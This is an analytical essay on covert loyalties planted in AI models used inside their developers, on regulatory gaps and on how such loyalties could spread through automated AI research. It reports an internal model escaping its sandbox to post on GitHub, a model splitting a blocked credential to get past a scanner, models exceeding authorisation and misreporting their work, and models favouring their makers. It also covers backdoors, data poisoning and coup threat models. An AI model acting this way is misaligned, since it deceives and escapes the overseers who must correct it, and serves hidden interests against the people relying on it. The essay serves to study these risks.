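# Covert loyalties in AI models used only inside their developer, and the reach of outside review

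## Internal deployment and where outside review begins

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for work inside the organisation that developed it, with no access for customers or the public. Developers commonly use a new frontier model this way before they sell it, and they may keep one in-house permanently. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though some laws define the term by the computing power used in training.

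Most outside scrutiny of AI starts around release, when a company makes a model available to customers or the public. In a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, the research organisation METR compared this approach to product safety tests, such as crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests make sense because the main danger is to the buyer. METR objected that a powerful AI model can endanger people who never buy or use it, and can do so while it is still inside the company.

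One such danger is a covert loyalty, which is a model's intentionally caused and undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. Much of the literature calls this a "secret loyalty". No confirmed case in an internal frontier model is public. If one existed, whoever planted it could exploit it for months before the model's release, or for as long as the model was in use if it was never released, and the people best placed to notice would work for the developer. It therefore matters a good deal when external review begins. External review means examination of a model, or of a developer's claims about it, by people the developer does not control.

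### Development, internal use and release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, when engineers are still building the tool. The company has deployed the tool once staff rely on it for tasks and the company gets value from it, even if nobody outside has heard of it.

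Even with a clear definition, it can be hard to tell when internal deployment begins. For example, a few engineers might try a new model on some code, their colleagues start using it, someone connects it to the company's servers, and after two months the team can't easily work without it, though no one formally decided to deploy it. A model that helps to design its successor is even harder to classify, because it is both a working tool and part of a research project.

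A model also doesn't have to be deployed to affect the outside world. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was still in training and meant to be offline exploited a weakness in DNS (the internet's address system) and reached a public chatbot. This happened during development, as Kwon and Casper define it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

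### The model and the system around it

A model consists of a trained network's architecture and its weights, the numbers learned in training. An AI system is the model together with the tools, permissions and interface through which it acts. Stix and colleagues prefer the broader term "AI system" because prompts, searchable databases and similar additions strongly influence what a model can do. The same model can run in a chat window or as an agent with credentials for a company's servers, and a reviewer who tests only the chat window learns little about the agent.

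Companies usually train the models they release to refuse harmful requests, then add content filters and usage limits. Internally, they often run a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests, including harmful ones. Kwon and Casper explain that the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, the company controls the environment, and refusals get in the way of research. METR gives the example of an image generator without filters or watermarks, which could produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know that such a generator exists have less reason to doubt a picture and are easier to fool.

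Permissions can differ even more than safeguards. An internal system may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees may be able to rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any request), change its behavioural guidelines or connect new tools. Kwon and Casper point out that such an employee could cause the system to do harm, either on purpose or through a badly written prompt. A reviewer who received only the model's weights would not see these changes.

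It is hard to establish how far any of this holds at a given company. Kwon and Casper describe what internal systems often or sometimes have, and Stix and colleagues concede that no public evidence shows whether companies scrutinise their use of internal systems less. There is a little evidence that OpenAI does not. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, which the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarised as describing controls similar to those on external use. However, the card is OpenAI's own account, published on the day the models came out.

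### Waiting for release, or staying inside

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that internal use can be temporary or permanent. The best-known temporary case is GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its public release in 2023. Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, had a similar period of internal use. At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open mathematical problems and credited them to an internal version of its next major model, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI released Astra a month later.

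Permanent internal use is so far mostly a forecast. Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards it, because a developer that automates its own research with its best model pulls ahead of its rivals and has less reason to sell them access. The public record of 2026 does not settle whether they are right. Anthropic withheld a Claude model because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities and then released a version months later, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*. But outsiders cannot tell whether an unreleased model will be released later or kept private permanently, and a model whose existence stayed secret would not appear in the public record.

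*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) gives an unusually full account of one internal model. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods and gave some staff monitored access to it. In one test the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's chat tool, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet) and posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked a login credential the model was trying to use, so the model split it into two pieces and reassembled it later.

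OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to hold on to its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. Staff then replayed a small set of the old situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access. It mentions no outside reviewer at any stage, so it is unknown whether one took part.

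OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September, after internal tests in which the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. In The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". This suggests a lower bar for internal use, although Jain does not say how much lower. Mint's coverage cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, but they are for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It is not publicly known whether anyone outside OpenAI tested GPT-6.1, or whether the company's staff kept using it after the cancellation.

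The third OpenAI model of that year is known almost entirely through its mathematical results. On 6 October the company published new results from a model it did not name, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, drawn from roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed in an internal evaluation.

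OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the results, though the panel has not endorsed them. Anyone could read the papers, and by the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. All of this was review of the mathematics. A proof can be correct whatever else the model is disposed to do, so checking it doesn't show how the model behaves with access to a company's servers. Whether outsiders tested the model itself is unknown. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not connect it with the manuscripts, and it may or may not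 be the same model.

### The checks on a released model

GPT-6.2 Astra is a good comparison because much of its release process is documented. OpenAI's own staff tested its capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. They concluded that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for self-improvement. It was the first model released by OpenAI to meet that self-improvement threshold.

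Outside testers got access next. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received it on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of the same model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI responded with an updated variant that refused every request on that test.

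The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes trials on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The institute published it on 1 December, two weeks after the model's release. Outside testers had looked at alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers and users intend) in the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the institute and by Apollo Research, where Stix and several co-authors work.

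A system card is a developer's description of a model's testing and safeguards. OpenAI published the one for GPT-6.2 on release day, and outsiders began to examine it. thezvi drew attention to OpenAI's admissions that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. From release day on, customers could use the model, researchers could probe it and journalists could ask about it.

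| Check | Who controls it | What happens if the model stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer | Can still take place, but the results stay private unless the company publishes them |
| Government or third-party tests | The developer grants access; the tester runs the tests | Missing unless the company invites someone in |
| Published system card | The developer writes it; anyone can read it | Usually missing, since companies write these cards for releases |
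| Use and scrutiny by customers, researchers and journalists | Nobody in particular | Missing, apart from leaks, whistleblowers and whatever the company chooses to show |

The outside tests that a released model goes through provide only limited evidence about covert loyalties. SecureBio was looking for biological misuse and the institute's cyber team for hacking skill, and a covert loyalty would fall outside both jobs. Release mainly adds thousands of users with different interests, who try the model on things its developer never thought of. Some of them would be glad to catch it favouring someone.

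The checks also come late, even for a model that reaches the public. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before launch. OpenAI's staff were also using the model before launch, and nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that they started only when SecureBio got access. METR objects to this order of events because a test run after employees have started using a model cannot prevent them from misusing it for ideological or practical reasons. Nor can it prevent theft of the weights or stop the model from pursuing goals nobody intended. METR calls pre-release tests likely necessary, but it also asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to disclose how they manage the risks of models that the public cannot see.

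OpenAI concluded instead from its long-horizon model that a period of internal use is itself a safety measure, since customers would otherwise have discovered the model's failures. The case supports this conclusion, because testing in advance missed the failures and limited use under close monitoring exposed them. The argument works for faults that a company wants to find, but it is much weaker for a loyalty that the company's leaders ordered, because those leaders employ the people who watch the monitors.

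### Three gaps in regulation

Law could in principle provide the scrutiny that the market does not. Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, as they stood in January 2026. They found three weaknesses that recur in some form across all four. They trace these to product regulation, where legislators tend to assume that a company builds a product and then sells it, and that the danger starts with the sale.

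The first weakness is unclear scope. Legal duties that attach to "deployment" or to placing a product on the market may not cover a model used only in-house. Research exemptions make this worse, because much internal use can pass as research. Even where legislators explicitly covered internal use, they left key terms undefined. Kwon and Casper accept that the line is hard to draw, because a narrow research exemption would burden ordinary experiments and a broad one would let a company relabel operational work as research.

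Assessments also go out of date. Customers want a stable product, so developers tend to release models in distinct versions that can be tested. Without that pressure, engineers working on an internal model can retrain it on the company's own code, give it new tools, connect it to other models or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be substantially different, but if the company decides what counts as a significant change, it can treat each adjustment as too small to report. OpenAI's long-horizon model shows how quickly a model can change. The company announced one of the model's mathematical results in May, and by 20 July it had paused the model, retrained it, put it under a new monitor and returned it to staff. A reviewer's report from May would have described a different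 system from the one in use in July. Reviewers would likewise miss a loyalty added between two assessments.

The last problem is that regulators do not know which internal models exist. They can learn about a released model from user reports, independent research, press coverage and competitors, even if its developer does not cooperate, but for an internal model they depend on the company. Kwon and Casper note that a regulator may need to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to show that the law applies to it, but often cannot demand those facts until it has done so. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing. AI developers have trade secrets to protect, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge, but so do nuclear and drug companies.

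Events in 2026 showed that internal deployment can produce signals outside the company, so Kwon and Casper's claim that it produces none is now a little too strong. OpenAI's long-horizon model left its contest entry on a public website, where other participants saw it and built on it before the company closed the entry. In June, an OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems without authorisation, and Helsinki Times reported in the autumn that the company had apologised and admitted that it should have told the authorities sooner. These signals exist because an AI system did something conspicuous outside the company. A model that quietly favoured one person's interests in the code it wrote or the advice it gave employees would leave its traces in internal records, and a regulator would have to know to look there.

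## Whom an internal model could covertly serve

Even a regulator with access to a company's internal records would need to know what counts as a covert loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses "principal" for the actor who benefits, which could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. Under its definition, a loyalty is secret if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, spells out a further requirement, that someone caused the tendency on purpose. Without this requirement, a chatbot that flattered a famous politician only because of leanings it picked up from its training text could count.

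### How a loyalty activates and acts

Kwon and colleagues describe these loyalties along two dimensions. One is activation breadth, the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant is covertly loyal to one supplier. At the narrow end, it favours the supplier only when a request contains a certain code word. At the broad end, it checks every email, budget and meeting note for a chance to help the supplier.

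Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do. At the narrow end, the attacker has fixed the action in advance, so the purchasing assistant might add 5% to every rival's quoted price. At the broad end, the model uses its own judgement, and might forward a rival's bid a day late, suggest a friendly colleague for the selection panel, or behave perfectly for six months because an audit is under way.

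A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions resembles a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider basic backdoors already feasible. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into small models, and auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to find the loyalties.

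A model whose loyalty is broad on both dimensions is more like a human spy. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to act this way but might gain them soon. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, points out that the benefit of controlling AI systems grows as they become more capable and autonomous. By that reasoning, a developer's best internal agents are among the most attractive targets.

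### Obedience, accidents and ordinary service

A model can be openly loyal to a leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), use the term "singular loyalty" for AI systems that answer to one person or a small group. If everyone at a company knows its research agents take orders from the chief executive, the loyalty may be unwise, but it isn't covert. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as those a developer writes into its model spec (the document that describes how its models should behave). But market pressure and public scrutiny are weaker for a model that no customer has seen.

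An openly obedient model can be used to make later models covertly loyal. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, and management replies that these would hurt productivity. If legally ordered to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, the system would comply.

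Accidental misalignment is different because it has no principal. When OpenAI's long-horizon model posted its contest entry to GitHub, no hidden person stood to gain. But an accident can still benefit a particular person, as it would if a model learned to defer to its developer's chief executive without anyone planning it. This would look much like a planted loyalty from the outside, but the chief executive would have less to hide and more reason to let the engineers fix it.

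An in-house assistant is supposed to help the company, so drafting the best honest case for a product is ordinary service to an employer, as it would be for a company lawyer. The problem arises when the people who rely on the assistant's work are wrong about whom it serves, for example when staff think a summary is neutral but the model has left out whatever would embarrass one executive.

### Undisclosed to whom?

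With a public chatbot, the developer, the business that builds on it and the customer are usually separate parties, so it is fairly clear who doesn't know about a covert loyalty. When a model is used only inside its developer, all three may be the same company. If a chief executive tells two engineers to make the model favour her, it is unclear whether the company counts as having been told, since three of its people know, including the one who runs it.

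Whether a loyalty is covert when some people know about it depends on the roles of those who don't. Directors supervise the chief executive, so hiding a loyalty from the board defeats that supervision even if the whole management team knows. Staff act on the model's code and advice every day. Auditors need to know what they are auditing, and regulators may not know that the model exists. A loyalty can sensibly be called covert if its makers hide it from anyone who relies on the model's work or is responsible for checking it, and who would act differently if they knew.

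The four cases in the table are hypothetical, and none describes a known event.

| Case | What happens | Who benefits | Who doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An infiltrator makes a research agent loyal to a foreign state | The foreign state | Everyone at the company except the infiltrator |
| B | Engineers make a research agent loyal to the chief executive, on that person's orders | The chief executive | The board, most staff and outside reviewers |
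| C | An advisory model tilts board papers towards the chief executive | The chief executive | The board, and perhaps the staff who prepare the papers |
| D | A model covertly favours the company in material prepared for regulators | The company | Regulators, and perhaps the staff who sign the material |

In case A, the company's leaders are victims and would want an outside reviewer to succeed. Banerjee and Aarne tell a similar story, set in 2028. Chinese operatives trick several engineers into giving up their credentials, learn how the company filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with poisoned code that passes the filters. Their story ends with a coding agent that millions of people use, but case A doesn't require a release, because the agent could serve the foreign state from inside the developer's research team.

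Some of this is already possible on a small scale. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public repositories. DeepSeek later used those repositories to train its R1 model, and the text gave users a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Neither result involved a principal, and bypassing a chatbot's safeguards falls far short of creating an agent that works for a government.

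In cases B and C, an investigation would expose the chief executive, who also has the most power to stop it. The cases differ mainly in how much the model has to do. The research agent in case B has to do something useful for the chief executive while it writes code and runs experiments, whereas the advisory model in case C could serve the chief executive by listing their preferred option first and describing the alternatives slightly less favorably.

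Case D is the hardest to tell apart from ordinary service because regulators expect a company to argue its side. But suppose the company asks a model for a neutral summary of 40 safety tests, and the model describes the three failures as "areas for further study". If someone trained or told the model to do that, and the regulator believes the summary is neutral, the loyalty is covert even if many employees know about it.

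### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

The best-known real episode involved a released model. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison recounts in *Grok* (2025) that he paid $22.50 for a month's subscription and reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it answered "Israel". Its visible reasoning showed that it had first searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, with the explanation that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

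The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, he got a long reply with a table of arguments from both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users also saw Grok search for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

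Willison then checked whether Grok had been instructed to consult Musk's views. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to seek sources representing all sides of a controversy and did not mention Musk. His best guess was that Grok often looked for Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

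By 13 July, xAI had added a comment to the system prompt saying that this was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. Two days later, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's. It said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own as an AI, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. Willison (2025) recorded the new instruction in a follow-up post. Under it, Grok was to base its responses on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

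No one has shown that anybody at xAI intended the behaviour. Willison reached his explanation before xAI published its own, which supports his account. However, he could see only the prompts and the visible reasoning, and xAI was describing its own product. Kwon and colleagues cite the episode because the model consulted one person's views without any disclosure that it would, which is well documented. Without evidence of intent, the episode doesn't meet the definition of a covert loyalty.

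An earlier instruction to Grok was meant to favor particular people, but it was not secret. In February 2025, users found a line in the chatbot's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who he said had made the change without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved and that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Users could find the line because xAI let anyone read its prompts.

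Outsiders caught both problems quickly, but they could buy the product, read its prompts and, in July, see a record of the model's searches. People outside the company can do none of this with an internal model.

### Favouritism that nobody may have planted

Willison's explanation is plausible because models seem to favour their makers with very little prompting. In the experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling a model which model it was affected how favourably it treated the company behind it and that company's chief executive. Models told they were "Kingo", made by an invented company called "Ramp AI", strongly preferred Ramp AI, even though they could have learned nothing about it in training. Fame also affected how models rated real chief executives, and models given no identity cue consistently rated Google's Sundar Pichai highest.

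Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for the same tendency in how models discuss bad news. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 prompts, such as questions about whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper measured whether a company's models were more favourable to that company in particular, after correcting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was to all the companies. They had registered their method in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives a desired result.

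Models from four companies went easier on their own maker. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. There was no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one of the most lopsided answers, a later Grok model responded to a post about the Musk searches by calling them "a transient reasoning quirk" that gave users no reason to change anything.

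Finke and Casper don't know why this happens. A company could have trained its models to protect its reputation deliberately, or by accident, say by including its employees' cheerful internal messages in the training data. A model could also have developed the habit without any push from its developer. At all four companies, the newest models were the least partial, which might be progress, but they might also have been better at recognising a test.

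Forecasts show a similarly mixed pattern. *Value Leakage (2026)* tested models with a social media post about whether large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can) by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's probability was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its maker, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

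These results make case D harder to prove. The tilt that Finke and Casper found shows up only in statistics over many answers, so a regulator reading one report couldn't see it. Even if the regulator analyzed enough answers to find a tilt, the company could reply, perhaps correctly, that models do this by themselves.

### Leaders, states and the coup argument

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought make the most alarming case for taking planted loyalties seriously. They observe that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and that any of these people can refuse. If AI systems replace them, a leader no longer needs their consent. They assume AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and they stress that this is far beyond the systems of 2025.

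They identify three ways such AI could help a small group take over a country. The group could rely on an AI workforce that is openly loyal to it, on systems with secret loyalties, or on exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. These also reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive could have openly obedient research agents build a secret loyalty into later models. Military systems derived from those models might eventually carry the same loyalty, which would have been built in years before a defence ministry tested the systems.

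Forethought thinks a secret loyalty would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company, though it also considers officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Executives have a lot of power over their companies, so they could demand unmonitored access to the best models, perhaps citing productivity or legal caution, and steer computing power towards their own projects.

Banerjee and Aarne's list of attackers is broader: nation states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training infrastructure, use helpful-only models and get around security rules, and their jobs will be among the last to go when AI research is automated. He expects several states to have people inside frontier companies by then. This argument shows that these people would have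 the opportunity, not that any executive or government has tried to give a model a covert loyalty, and many people with the opportunity wouldn't want to.

For the coup scenario to succeed, the loyalty also has to work, survive in later models, go undetected in military testing and reach enough weapons systems to matter. This would be harder if the military bought from several suppliers. Cases B and C require much less, because a chief executive who only wants to keep the job or win an argument with the board doesn't need military force.

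### How likely is any of this?

Training a loyalty into a model might not produce the loyalty its principal wanted. In experiments, researchers gave models extra training on insecure computer code, and the models then endorsed violence and claimed that AI should enslave humans. By the same mechanism, a model trained to favour one chief executive might end up flattering every manager at the company, and people would notice. The loyalty would also have to last. Engineers keep retraining internal models, so if a loyalty is planted nine months into a year of training, ordinary training could remove it in the remaining three.

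Banerjee doubts that bad generalisation will stop an attacker, because the narrow loyalties that researchers have trained so far mostly stayed within their intended limits. But the evidence is thin. In hand-checked samples of 20 from Lamerton and Roger's trained models, the loyal behaviour appeared 40% of the time in the smallest and largest of three sizes and 50% in the middle one. Extreme prompts also drew loyal-looking answers from models with no planted loyalty, including in 70% of the sample from the smallest model. A loyalty that appeared only half the time would be of little use to an attacker, and a broad loyalty in a frontier model would be harder to get right.

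A failed attempt to make AI systems covertly loyal could still be dangerous. Forethought considers a coup plotter who relies on AI systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power for themselves.

People involved in the plot could also expose it. Forethought concedes that planting a loyalty in a prominent model today takes a lot of technical work and would be very hard to do unnoticed. In case B, the chief executive would need engineers to prepare data, run the training and keep quiet, and any of them could go to the board or the press. Forethought argues that automation removes these witnesses, because the chief executive has to instruct only the AI agents that do the work. The instructions might survive in a chat log, but that helps only if someone outside the chief executive's control keeps the log and reads it.

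One person can already change a model's behavior by editing its prompt, as the xAI employee who shielded Musk and Trump did with one line of text. Editing a prompt is much easier than changing a model's training, but a prompt is also much easier for others to read, which is how the employee's line was discovered. At present, an attacker has to choose between editing the prompt, which leaves plain evidence, and changing the training, which involves more people. Automated research would reduce the number of people needed for training, so the objection that conspirators might talk is strong now but gets weaker as companies automate more of the work.

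Others would put accidental misalignment first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies are giving research work to AI agents whose alignment they cannot guarantee, and that people check very little of what the agents do. The paper calculates from Anthropic's reports that the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which staff review about 50. OpenAI's figures imply that its systems escalate between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. If misaligned agents end up running the research, they could cause great harm without any human plotting it.

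The record so far supports this ordering. The publicly known incidents with internal models in 2026 involved agents that went beyond their instructions. Nobody has traced any of them to a planted loyalty, though such a loyalty would be harder to notice. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. They use this to argue that accidental misalignment could go unnoticed, but the result is at least as worrying for deliberate tampering.

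A planted loyalty is in some ways an easier problem than an accidental goal. Kwon and colleagues note that a planted loyalty has a specific principal, which gives investigators something to look for, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. Much of the same monitoring would help with both, but monitoring that depends on a chief executive's good faith would not help against a loyalty that the executive ordered.

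Cases C and D look the most feasible with 2026 technology, because neither requires a model that can scheme for months or a company that has automated its research. For case C, one sentence in the system prompt of the model that drafts the board papers could be enough, as long as no director asks to see the prompt.

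## How a loyalty could spread through automated AI research

The research agents in cases A and B would be more useful to their principals than an adviser would, because they help to build other models. If a loyal agent passed its loyalty on to its successor, nobody would have to plant it again. Whether this could happen depends on how much models now contribute to AI research, and on whether a tendency in one model can carry over to the next.

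### How much of the work models do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts only lines merged to production, and Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

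The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

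In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tried to measure the research more directly. Its index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" work at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work reached AL5.

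Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

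All these figures come from the companies themselves. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast (possibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

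### Ways to influence a successor

To build a new model, a company has to assemble training data, write the training code, experiment with different methods and evaluate the result. A research model can take part in all of these steps without being fully autonomous.

A loyalty could spread most directly through training data. Companies often use existing models to write example answers for a new model, or to score its answers during training. If the examples or scores favour someone, the new model may learn to favour them too.

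Code matters because it determines which data the new model sees and what the training rewards. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Such a reviewer is useful against honest mistakes, but it would be much less useful if it shared a loyalty with the model that wrote the code.

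A model that runs experiments also influences which methods people choose. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Because the research was about controlling future models, an agent with a covert loyalty in the same job would have been helping to design the supervision of its own successors.

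Companies also use models as graders. Anthropic, for example, uses a Claude judge to decide whether its coding sessions succeeded. A grader with a covert loyalty could mark a slanted answer as neutral, and the staff who read the average score would have no reason to check it.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI has almost fully automated AI research, and a loyal model tampers with development so that every later model at the company has the same loyalty. These systems eventually seize power. The author thinks that such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research, and that today's systems fall well short of that. Even a model with a less ambitious loyalty would have to influence its successor without damaging it or attracting attention.

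### Subliminal learning

A successor might also pick up a tendency without tampering, just by training on an older model's output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can happen when the output seems unrelated to the tendency.

Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then used them to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher showed no such increase. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems instead.

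The researchers then used a misaligned teacher and removed anything that looked harmful from its output. Students trained on what remained gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

The effect generally occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, the network from which both were trained. When Cloud and colleagues paired models with different bases, the trait mostly did not transfer.

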